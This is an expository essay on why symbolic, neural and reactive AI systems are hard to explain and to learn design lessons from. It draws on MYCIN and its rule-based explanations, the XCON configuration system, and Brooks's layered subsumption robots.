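# Why Neural and Reactive AI Systems Are Hard to Explain and Hard to Learn Design Lessons From

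## Symbolic, connectionist and reactive systems: the terms and the trade-off

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how they store knowledge. In a rule-based program, an engineer writes the knowledge down as rules and facts that people can read. A neural network stores it in a large set of numbers adjusted by training. Some robots store almost no knowledge and run on short links from sensors to motors. Neural networks and sensor-driven robots have often handled camera images, noise and cluttered rooms better than rule-based programs. However, their builders often struggle to explain how these systems work, which makes it hard to say what the next machine should copy from them. An AI system is inscrutable when nobody can explain its behaviour in terms that people can state, check and use to predict it.

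Ashok Goel, who edited *AI Magazine* from 2016 to 2021, remembers calls in the late 1980s for techniques to explain what opaque networks were doing, and he heard the same calls again in the early 2020s. The systems have grown larger since the 1980s. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write of computer scientists who "have created systems that they do not understand". They mean the large language models behind chatbots, whose solutions take the form of billions of weighted connections. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), methods for explaining these models still leave much of what the models do unexplained.

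### Three ways to avoid a chair

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room without hitting a chair. Its controller, the part that turns inputs into actions, could take several forms.

An engineer can program a robot to avoid obstacles by writing rules about named objects. A vision program turns the camera image into statements such as "chair, one metre ahead, to the left". One rule classifies a chair as an obstacle, and another makes the robot steer right when an obstacle is near on the left. This is a symbolic system, which means that it keeps its knowledge in discrete expressions that a person can read, combine and change one at a time. To make the robot avoid dogs as well, the engineer adds the rule "a dog is an obstacle", and every rule about obstacles then applies to dogs, provided that the vision program can detect them.

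A second engineer trains a neural network to steer directly from pixels. In the basic design described in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), simple units pass signals along weighted links, each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the signals it receives, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until given inputs produce suitable outputs. Someone might steer the robot around the furniture by hand for a few hours, record the images and the steering, and let the algorithm adjust the weights until the network steers much as the person did. The result is a connectionist system, which stores its knowledge in numerical connection weights. It may have no single unit or weight that stands for "chair".

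The third engineer fits a distance sensor on each side and connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side. When the left sensor detects something close, the right wheel slows and the robot turns right. A reactive system like this maps current sensor signals to action with no central symbolic model of the world. In his robotics lecture slides, *Control Architectures*, Jenkins also rules out stored history and look-ahead planning. Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, based a way of building robots on this tight coupling of sensing to action, as an alternative to the older practice of working from a central model.

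"Connectionist" describes where the knowledge sits, and "reactive" describes what lies between sensing and acting. The labels can therefore overlap. A pixels-to-steering network that keeps no memory of earlier images is both. The pair of crossed wires is reactive and contains no trained weights at all. A real robot of the kind is Toto, which Mataric built at MIT around 1990 and describes in a robotics textbook. Toto carried a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by sound, and the lowest level of its controller was a reactive program that kept it from bumping into walls and people. Mataric wrote that program by hand. (Toto as a whole did more than react: higher levels recognised corridors and walls and built up a map of them.)

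Each line of a hand-written reactive program can be easy to read, such as "If the left sonar reads under half a metre, turn right." But what the robot does over ten minutes depends as much on the room as on the program, and the program doesn't describe the room. Mataric makes a similar point about robots built from many simple behaviours, whose overall conduct comes from how those behaviours interact with one another and with the surroundings.

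It is also easy to credit a system with a rule that it does not contain. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives the example of a thermostat. An observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it only behaves in accordance with that rule, which appears nowhere inside the device. For Harnad, a system is symbolic only if it represents its rules explicitly, manipulates its symbols by their shape alone, and combines them into larger expressions whose meanings depend systematically on the parts. By that test, the crossed wires do not contain the rule "avoid chairs", even though they produce that behaviour.

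Goel finds the usual labels misleading for another reason. In his view, the symbolic school cares about using prior knowledge, with symbols as a convenient notation, while the connectionist school cares about learning associations from data with little prior knowledge. He adds that supposedly knowledge-free networks contain plenty of knowledge from their engineers, such as an architecture that recognises an object wherever it appears in the picture. His warning about the word "connectionist" is fair, because a network's designers could explain their choices of architecture even if its weights are unreadable.

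### What symbols buy, and what they cost

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made the strongest claim for symbols. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols, which are physical patterns, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that any system that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence.

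They meant this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace it to a philosophical tradition in which the mind holds elements that combine the way facts in the world do. The two contrast it with the opposite intuition, that AI should start by modelling the brain.

Newell and Simon's definition of designation covers objects outside the machine. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The definition states what this link must achieve but not how to build it. Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which starts from that gap, is how symbols can get their meaning from something other than further symbols or the people who read them. He compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only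 to more definitions, so the learner never finds out what the words mean.

An engineer can ignore Harnad's question about meaning and the mind, but still has to connect symbols to objects. In the first chair robot, all the difficulty is in the vision program, which has to decide which patches of brightness are a chair. Harnad complains that proponents of symbolic AI treated this as attaching a camera to a finished reasoning module, and so badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. The other two robots never have to decide that something is a chair, so they cannot get it wrong. They still work in front of a cardboard box that nobody wrote a rule for, if the box looks enough like the training images or returns an echo.

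According to Harnad, a pure symbol system lacks a connection between its symbols and what they refer to. A pure network has that connection, but its internal patterns can't be separated and recombined in a way that anyone can read systematically. He proposes combining the two, with a network that learns to connect the names "horse" and "stripes" to sensory input. Someone who has never seen a zebra could then identify one from the expression "horse and stripes".

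Both sides of the trade-off are less clear-cut than they sound. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) observes that adding one rule at a time works well at first, but that beyond toy problems each new rule is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. A person can therefore read every rule without knowing what the whole set will do. Minsky criticized networks just as strongly, writing that a trained network can do only what it has learned, and that a different task would in general require changing its weights completely.

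That second criticism is weaker than it used to be. Griffiths and colleagues describe language models that learn a new task from a few examples in their input, with no change to the weights. They also report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Networks can now recombine what they have learned to a degree that critics once thought only symbols allowed. They are still brittle in some ways, and Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings or odd capitalisation can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it should have refused. But the larger remaining loss is for engineers, because nobody can yet isolate the part of a network that does the recombining and read it as one reads a rule.

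Newell and Simon's hypothesis is harder to judge for the same reason. A network with general intelligence looks like a counterexample unless analysis finds a symbol system at work inside it, so settling the question requires understanding the networks first. Griffiths and colleagues take seriously both the idea that networks implement symbols and the idea that they do without them, and expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

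### Levels of description

These systems are hard to explain partly because two people can both describe a system correctly and still seem to disagree. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level, which he called computational, covers what a device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, for instance decimal digits and the schoolroom method of starting from the right and carrying.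 The bottom level is the hardware. Different hardware can carry out the same algorithm, as when a child with a pencil adds by the same method as the register's wires and transistors.

Each level only loosely constrains the others. All three chair robots could share the top-level description "reach the far wall without touching anything" and have almost nothing in common at the lower levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses Marr's levels to make sense of a similar case, in which earlier analyses of small trained networks disagreed about the circuits even though the networks shared a solution at a more abstract level.

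Marr also noticed that every representation makes some information easy to get at and other information harder. The decimal numeral 37 shows the number's tens and units, while the binary numeral 100101 shows the powers of two that make it up. Choosing between symbols and weights involves a similar trade-off. The word "chair" makes an object's category explicit but omits the shading on its left leg, which a controller may need to judge a gap.

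Griffiths and colleagues would divide the work by level, using symbols to describe the abstract problems that people and machines have to solve and networks to describe how they approximate the solutions. Goel also likes Marr's scheme, but reports that many connectionists do not accept it. They have some reason to doubt it, because the designer of a cash register knows the theory of addition before building anything, while the designer of a trained network knows the objective that training rewarded but has to discover the algorithm afterwards, and there may not be one short enough to write down.

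### What people want when they ask for an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of the chair robot may want to know how it works inside, or what it will do in an unfamiliar room with a glass table. After an accident, they will probably want to know why it made one particular turn. These are different kinds of explanation, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others.

The mathematician Seymour Papert learned this from perceptrons, very simple neural networks that he and Minsky studied in the 1960s. Although they knew exactly how perceptrons worked, Papert (1988) recalls in *One AI or Many?* that they sometimes took years to prove or refute a single conjecture about what perceptrons could do. Some of the answers were far from obvious. A small single-layer perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but learning to tell whether a figure is one connected object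 or several takes a very large network.

Researchers can also predict how a system will behave without examining its inner workings. Ku and colleagues describe researchers who started only from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text. They reasoned that a model should do better when the right answer is a common string of text, even on tasks where commonness should be irrelevant. They then asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. As predicted, its accuracy depended on the answer: it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. These scores are no guide to current models.

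Individual decisions are easiest to explain in symbolic systems, which can list the rules they applied. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, the AI researcher Walid Saba imagines two machines that both evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One contains definitions of addition and multiplication and can show its steps, while the other has learned from many worked examples and can only produce the answer. Saba concludes that explanation, understanding and generalisation each require the other two. The contrast is useful, but the conclusion is too strong, because the networks that Griffiths and colleagues survey generalise to new combinations, at least imperfectly, and people still cannot explain how.

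A reason is also easy to make up. "It wanted the room warmer" seems to explain why the thermostat switched on the furnace, but nothing in the thermostat corresponds to wanting. A stated reason explains a decision only if what it mentions helped produce that decision.

### What one system teaches about the next

Newell and Simon thought of each new program as an experiment. They said programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can look inside. If a theorem prover's search grows out of control, its builders can find the flaw by running the program a few times and inspecting it, without building a hundred copies, and then go on to the next attempt. What they learn is design knowledge, which transfers when it works in a different system, task or environment.

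The most concrete form is a reusable part. The chair-finding program from the first robot might go into a second robot unchanged. A method is more general. The procedure that trained the pixels-to-steering network can also train networks for other jobs, even if the weights it produced are useless on a robot whose camera sits half a metre higher. An engineer can apply such a method for years with only a rough idea of why it works.

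Understanding why something works is rarer, and it lets an engineer know when to stop copying it. Toto kept close to walls. A builder who noticed only that this helped might make every later robot stay close to walls. Mataric knew it helped because Toto needed accurate sonar readings for its map, and sonar is most likely to be accurate at short and intermediate distances. This suggests that another sonar robot should also stay near walls, but a robot with a good laser scanner may not need to.

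Two questions follow for any AI system, whether symbolic, connectionist or reactive. The first is what its builders could explain: the mechanism, the behaviour in new conditions, or the reason for a decision. The second is what carried over to another system: a part, a method, or an understanding of why it worked.

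## MYCIN and XCON: expert systems written as explicit rules

Expert systems are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow kind of problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers usually built them by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. These programs are therefore a test of whether readable knowledge is enough to make an AI system easy to explain and learn from.

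MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford started the project in 1972, partly to find out whether a program made of rules could perform well, stay easy to change and make sense to its users. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

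### One rule and one consultation

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of rule 543. It concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

- IF the infection to treat is meningitis,
- and the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial,
- and the meningitis is bacterial,
- and the patient is taking corticosteroids,
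- THEN the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The numbers are certainty factors. Clancey found that they generally mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important it was to consider that organism when choosing a treatment, so they are not simply probabilities, although they look like them.

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To decide which organism was causing an infection, it collected the rules with conclusions about organisms and checked the conditions of each. An unknown condition became a new goal, and the program looked for rules that could settle it. When the rules couldn't supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it.

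In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program has established the first three conditions of rule 543 for a patient named J. Smith. It must still determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids, which suppress the immune system. Under rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection) is definitely not immunosuppressed. So the program prompts the doctor to say whether Smith is a compromised host.

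The doctor types WHY instead of answering, and the program prints rule 343. A second WHY brings up rule 395, and a third brings up rule 543, with its first three conditions marked as established. The doctor then answers no, so Smith is not immunosuppressed and has not received corticosteroids, and rule 543 fails on its fourth condition. Afterwards the doctor can ask how the program ruled out steroids, and the program cites rule 395 and the question that led to it.

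The WHY command looked up the rule that contained the current goal and printed what that rule would help to conclude. The HOW command looked up the rules that had produced a conclusion. Because MYCIN printed the same rules it ran, its explanation of a decision matched the computation, which is not guaranteed when a language model writes out its reasoning.

### Ten patients and ten prescribers

A program can explain bad advice as clearly as good advice, so MYCIN's advice needed a separate test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared that advice with physicians' decisions on ten cases of meningitis, before anyone had identified the organism. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose varied and difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident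 and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the hospital had actually given was included as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist rating it thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

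| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted it (of 10) | Cases where it missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

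MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80 and tied with the hospital's doctors on the number of cases that most evaluators accepted. Like MYCIN, those doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and Yu and colleagues judged that one or none would have been enough in six of them.

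The sample was only ten cases, and the evaluators rejected about a third of MYCIN's prescriptions, partly because they disagreed with each other. In one case, four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN down. Overall, MYCIN appears to have performed about as well as specialists at choosing drugs from a written summary.

People had already examined the patient and decided which findings to include in the summary, so MYCIN never had to do that work. A robot with rules about chairs needs its vision program to do the same work.

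### Emptying the program and filling it again

MYCIN's medical rules were separate from the code that ran them, so the Stanford team could remove the rules and keep the backward-chaining interpreter, the arithmetic for certainty factors and the WHY and HOW commands. They called what remained EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Engineers added rules for other fields to build systems such as PUFF and SACON. PUFF interpreted breathing tests and reported what kind of lung disease the measurements suggested. SACON helped engineers choose a way to analyse a structure under load, using simple formulas to estimate its stresses and deflections.

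This is a clear case of a part that transferred. It worked because the interpreter did not depend on what the words in the rules meant. The WHY command would find the right rule whether the rules were about lungs or steel beams, and even if they were meaningless.

The people building each new system had to recreate everything specific to its field, including the goals, possible answers and rules. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that his colleague Jim Bennett learned from building SACON that experts also needed help organising rules they had thought of one at a time into lines of reasoning. EMYCIN's code did not provide this help, so the builders had to.

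The shell was also suited only to certain kinds of problem. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, observes that diagnosis programs mostly chain backwards and often need to reason about uncertainty, while programs that put parts together mostly chain forwards, from the facts they have to the next step, and rarely need uncertainty. MYCIN's machinery fit lung disease because diagnosing it is similar enough to diagnosing infection, but assembling a computer is a different kind of task.

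### The tetracycline rule

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. He remembers knowing what all the words meant but not understanding why the rule was correct. He had the same problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, because the students needed reasons that the rules did not contain.

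Clancey fills in the steps that the rule leaves out between a child's age and the decision not to prescribe tetracycline. The drug builds up in a young child's growing bones through a chemical process called chelation. This discolours the teeth, and the permanent teeth can turn black. People don't want black teeth, so doctors avoid the drug.

Leaving out the steps in between does no harm in ordinary cases, because they are the same for every young child, but it matters in unusual ones. If a six-year-old has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the best drug available, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can deliberately break it, because the child is better off alive with black teeth. MYCIN could not work that out. The reason would also help a doctor considering a new drug, since anything else that builds up in growing bone deserves the same caution.

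Clancey explains why adding the missing steps is harder than it sounds. An explanation has no natural place to stop, since explaining chelation, for example, leads to explaining chemical bonding. In practice, people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something familiar, such as the idea that a drug has a bad side effect. The designers also could not always get the reasons by asking physicians, who often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. A program that reasoned through every causal step might also be worse at diagnosis, because many of the steps can't be observed.

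Still, some of the reasons could be written down. Clancey describes a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by fitting them to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis was that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and are more susceptible to infection.

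The layout of the rules also hid some design decisions. The alcoholism rule requires the patient to be over 17 so that the program won't ask whether a small child drinks, but the condition looks like medical evidence. This works only if the age condition comes before the one about alcoholism, even though the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic.

The order of the rules was even less informative. MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. The program could ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. Someone who had read every rule could still mistakenly look for a medical reason for that order.

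Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) also note in *Expert Systems* that the knowledge written into systems like MYCIN often does not include its own limits. Clancey gives the example of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that patients normally encountered by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it infected people who had not made the trip. A physician who understood how the infection spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them, and it had no record of the conditions under which its rules were reliable.

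### Six thousand rules at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON, first known as R1, was a commercial system that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from the early 1980s to check customers' orders. The program took a list of parts, corrected errors and omissions, and produced diagrams of how the parts fitted together. Neumann quotes a rule that applies when the program is assigning power supplies. If a cabinet already contains a certain type of module and has space, but no power supply is available, the rule adds one of the right voltage and frequency to the order.

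Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about 50% of them changed every year, or roughly 60 rules a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from DEC, that 40 to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually. A computer company that keeps changing its products should expect many updates. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory, but the program was becoming harder to change.

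Part of the difficulty was that the rules had no fixed order. Any rule could run once its conditions held, and a built-in procedure chose among rules that were ready at the same time. But many steps in assembling a computer must happen in sequence. XCON's programmers enforced the sequence with extra conditions, such as "the current task is assigning a power supply", which other rules switched on and off. Neumann reports that they also used tricks over the years to force the right order, and that some rules covered more than one situation. A programmer changing a rule could not be sure of its original purpose.

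Suppose a programmer adds a rule that places an extra module in any free space in a cabinet. If it runs before the power supply rule, it may fill the remaining space, and the power supply rule will never run. Nobody has edited that rule, and each of the two looks sensible when read alone. Minsky warned about this kind of interaction. A system with 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs of rules, so nobody could check them all for such conflicts by reading.

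DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME and began rewriting XCON in it. RIME let programmers group rules by subtask. It also provided standard methods for carrying out a subtask. One method was to propose possible steps, eliminate the unsuitable ones, apply what remained and evaluate the result. Templates restricted the kinds of rules programmers could write. Programmers could now see what a rule was for without guessing from its conditions.

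Neumann regards RIME as only a partial remedy, because he thinks a rule language is a poor fit for this kind of problem. He points to SICONFEX, which Siemens developed in 1985 to configure operating systems for its process control computers. SICONFEX represented much of its knowledge as hierarchies of objects and used rules only in a minor role. It was still symbolic, so XCON's problems are evidence against large, loosely organised sets of rules more than against symbolic systems in general.

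### What the rules could explain

Clancey and DEC's engineers made similar repairs to very different programs. Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept general strategies for diagnosis, such as considering common causes first, separate from the medical facts. DEC's RIME also let programmers state the method for a subtask separately from the facts about computer parts. These repairs suggest that designers of expert systems in many other fields should write down how a program is supposed to use its knowledge, as well as the knowledge itself.

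People could learn that lesson because they could inspect the rules and work out what was missing, although Clancey reports that converting MYCIN's rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. Explicit symbols let engineers trace individual decisions and reuse the interpreter. But the rules did not record the reasons behind them, and XCON's programmers could not reliably predict the effects of a change.

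Writing more down can also make a system less flexible. Clancey discusses the advice to ask general questions before specific ones. A designer could replace it with exact conditions, for example that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then need information about both conditions, and it would not use the advice in other situations where it might help. Clancey notes that observations like these helped motivate research on reactive systems.

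## Brooks's robots: behaviour from layers without a world model

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s, thought that earlier robots depended too much on a central model of the world. The best known of these was Shakey, which researchers at the institute SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey's program turned sensor readings into a model of the room, searched the model for a plan and then carried out the plan. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) notes that Shakey and two later robots of the same kind were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in surroundings that people had partly arranged for them. They spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. One of the later robots, the Stanford Cart, failed when the sun moved, because the moving shadows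 caused errors in its estimate of its position.

Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's controller out of layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, without using a model of the room. The robots worked well in cluttered offices, but researchers had trouble predicting what a new robot would do or deciding which parts of an old one to copy.

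### Allen's three layers

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the basic component as a finite state machine, a simple device that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when a particular event occurs. Brooks gave each machine registers, which hold values, and timers. A message that arrives on a wire overwrites the value in a register. A message arriving or a timer running out can change the machine's state, and in some states the machine computes a value from its registers and sends the result out on another wire. Sensors write to some registers, and some outputs drive motors. The machines cannot read each other's registers.

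Brooks's first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors and could estimate its own movement from the rotation of its wheels (odometry). Its first layer avoided obstacles by treating each sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The layer added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, moved the robot in that direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was driving forward and something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved quickly away without hitting anything.

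The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it generates a random heading and adds the pushes from obstacles, and the sum replaces the first layer's direction. The stopping reflex still works. The third layer uses the sonar to find distant places and steers the robot towards them. Its heading replaces the random one, and the robot still adds the pushes from obstacles.

A higher layer takes control through suppression or inhibition. To suppress an input, a programmer attaches a new wire to the side of an existing one. A message on the new wire blocks messages on the old one for a short time and goes through in their place, and the receiving machine processes it like any other input. Inhibition blocks an output without replacing it. On most of Brooks's robots the block lasts 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages or the layer below takes over again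 almost at once.

Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and someone steps out on its right. The pushes from that side turn the robot left, off its heading. The third layer detects the detour from the odometry, without any signal from the first layer, and sends out a corrected heading.

Building in layers let Brooks's team keep what they had already tested. They got Genghis, a six-legged robot, to stand, then to walk without any sensing, then to adjust to rough ground, and eventually to follow people by their body heat. Brooks reports that they added each ability without altering the network that already worked.

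### Herbert and the drink cans

Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. It had 30 infrared sensors to detect nearby obstacles, a laser system that measured distances in front of it, and an arm with sensors on the hand. Fifteen behaviours controlled the arm.

Herbert's behaviours did not send messages to each other. Each one read sensors and sent commands to a network that settled conflicts over the motors. When the laser system detected something shaped like a can, one behaviour moved the robot until its arm was lined up with the object. The arm received no signal that a can was there. Its behaviours monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to search. Sensors on the arm located the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the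 hand close, and the arm pulled back.

Each action changed the robot's situation in a way that triggered the next one, so Herbert did not have to keep track of what was supposed to happen. Brooks's slogan for this was "the world is its own best model". If someone put a can straight into the hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back as if Herbert had found the can itself. But the hand had no way to check that the object was a can, so it could also close on something else, such as a full cup of coffee.

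### What Brooks thought AI had left out

Brooks believed that AI researchers did the hardest part of the work themselves and then credited their programs with intelligence. In a classic planning problem, a monkey has to use a box to reach some bananas. The program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. The researchers have already chosen which facts matter, and Brooks points out that deciding whether the bananas are rotten would take different ones. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares its main title with a 1991 paper by Brooks, quotes a similar example from that paper, in which a program's knowledge of chairs is that a person can sit or stand on them. Brooks argued that when researchers do this abstraction, they leave "little for the AI programs to do but search".

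This complaint applies to the MYCIN trial, because the program worked from summaries written by people. But choosing the drugs was still hard, so Brooks's point is better as a warning about what such a trial doesn't test than as a reason to dismiss the program.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while people have been writing for less than 5,000 years. He inferred that moving around and reacting to a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once those are in place. He acknowledged that the same dates could be read as evidence that progress sped up once symbols appeared, but answered that robots based on symbols had performed worse than robots like his. That comparison involved early versions of both approaches, on tasks such as moving through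 offices, where a reactive robot has the advantage.

Brooks accepted partial models of the world, but he rejected both explicit representations of goals inside the machine and AI's traditional schemes for representing knowledge. Readers often took him to mean that a robot should contain no representation of the world at all, and he later called criticism on that basis invalid.

The map in Mataric's robot Toto is an example of a partial model. When Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused behaviour came to represent it and formed links to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When a person chose a destination by pressing a button, activation spread from it along these links. This guided the robot from one landmark to the next, although no part of the program held the whole route. Toto represented places, but it had no central store of facts about them that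 the rest of the program could consult.

### Where the behaviour comes from

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon describes an ant walking across a beach. Pfeifer, in *Symbols, patterns, and behavior*, uses the example to distinguish an agent's behaviour from the mechanism inside it. The ant's path twists around pebbles and rocks, but most of this complexity comes from the beach. The ant does not store the path in its head, and may only be following rules such as turning right when there is an obstacle on the left.

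Wall-following robots work in a similar way. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes describes one that Mataric built. One module steers the robot towards the wall when it is farther away than a set distance, and another steers it away when it is too close. Suppose the set distance is 50 centimetres and the robot is rolling forward with a wall on its right. At 60 centimetres, the first module turns it slightly right. Once it is closer than 50 centimetres, the second module turns it left. These repeated corrections move the robot along the wall in a shallow zigzag, although neither module contains an instruction to follow the wall.

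The same program can behave differently when something outside it changes. If the wall is a row of filing cabinets with a gap, the measured distance jumps at the gap and the robot turns into it. If an engineer fits faster wheels without making the robot turn faster, it may hit the wall before the second module can steer it away. To predict the robot's path, someone needs to know its two rules, speed, turning rate and sensor range, as well as the layout of the room.

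The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued in his book *Vehicles* (1984) that invention is easier than analysis. The book describes imaginary machines whose sensors connect directly to their motors, like the chair-avoiding robot with crossed wires. An inventor starts with a mechanism and finds out what it does. An observer who has seen only the behaviour must search among the many mechanisms that could have produced it, and tends to guess one that is too complicated.

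Pfeifer gives an example of this with small robots called Didabots, which drove around an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. After about 20 minutes, most of the cubes were in two clusters and the rest were along the walls. The designers had programmed the robots only to avoid obstacles, but people who see pictures of this often say the robots are cleaning up.

The position of the sensors explains this behaviour. Each robot used one sensor at the front left and one at the front right, and neither could detect a cube straight ahead, so the robot kept driving and pushed the cube along. When it came near a second cube on one side, it turned away and left the two cubes together. Another cube was then more likely to end up in the same place.

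Here the designers could explain the behaviour and partly predict it. Pfeifer says that nobody can tell exactly where the clusters will form, but that one or two will almost certainly form in an arena with similar proportions. The explanation also suggests that a third sensor in the middle would make the robots better at avoiding obstacles, and that they would probably stop gathering the cubes.

Brooks accepted that it is sometimes hard to point to one place or event inside such a robot as the reason for an action. He argued that this did not make his robots hard to debug, because anyone can see how a robot is interacting with the world. Watching a robot helps with a fault that appears while someone is there, but it does not help predict what will happen in a building the robot has never entered.

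People also told Brooks that they could make his robots fail by changing the surroundings. He replied that preparing a robot for every unlikely puzzle makes it more complicated and therefore less robust. This is reasonable design advice, but a user still needs to know which changes can make the robot fail. Ian Horswill later developed a method for stating a robot's assumptions about its surroundings.

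### What the next robot could copy

Maes reviewed the field in 1994 and found that the subsumption architecture gave designers a philosophy, a programming language and some successful examples, but little guidance on how to build a new robot. Designers had to study each task and its surroundings, then work out by hand which module should take priority when two conflicted. In larger robots, the connections that settled these conflicts often became what she called "spaghetti", which was hard to debug.

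She listed reuse as an open problem and thought researchers had put too little effort into turning working pieces of one robot into parts for another. Her example is wall-following modules, which another robot could use if its sensors and environment were comparable. That condition is hard to meet because a wall-following module depends on the robot's speed, its sensors and the shape of the room. EMYCIN's interpreter, by contrast, worked equally well on rules about lungs and rules about steel beams.

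Another problem on the list was combining commands. In the subsumption architecture one message replaces another, so the robot cannot blend headings from two modules. Allen did add its heading to the pushes from obstacles, but only because its programmers had written that addition into the higher layers.

Researchers also could not prove in general what a network of modules would do. Maes describes a partial solution by Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein, whose compiler turned a formal description of a robot's goals and actions into a circuit. They could prove that the circuit would choose the right actions for those goals. But the designer had to express every goal and sensor reading as true or false, which limited the kinds of robot that were practical to build. The robot would also misbehave if the designer misdescribed the effects of its actions.

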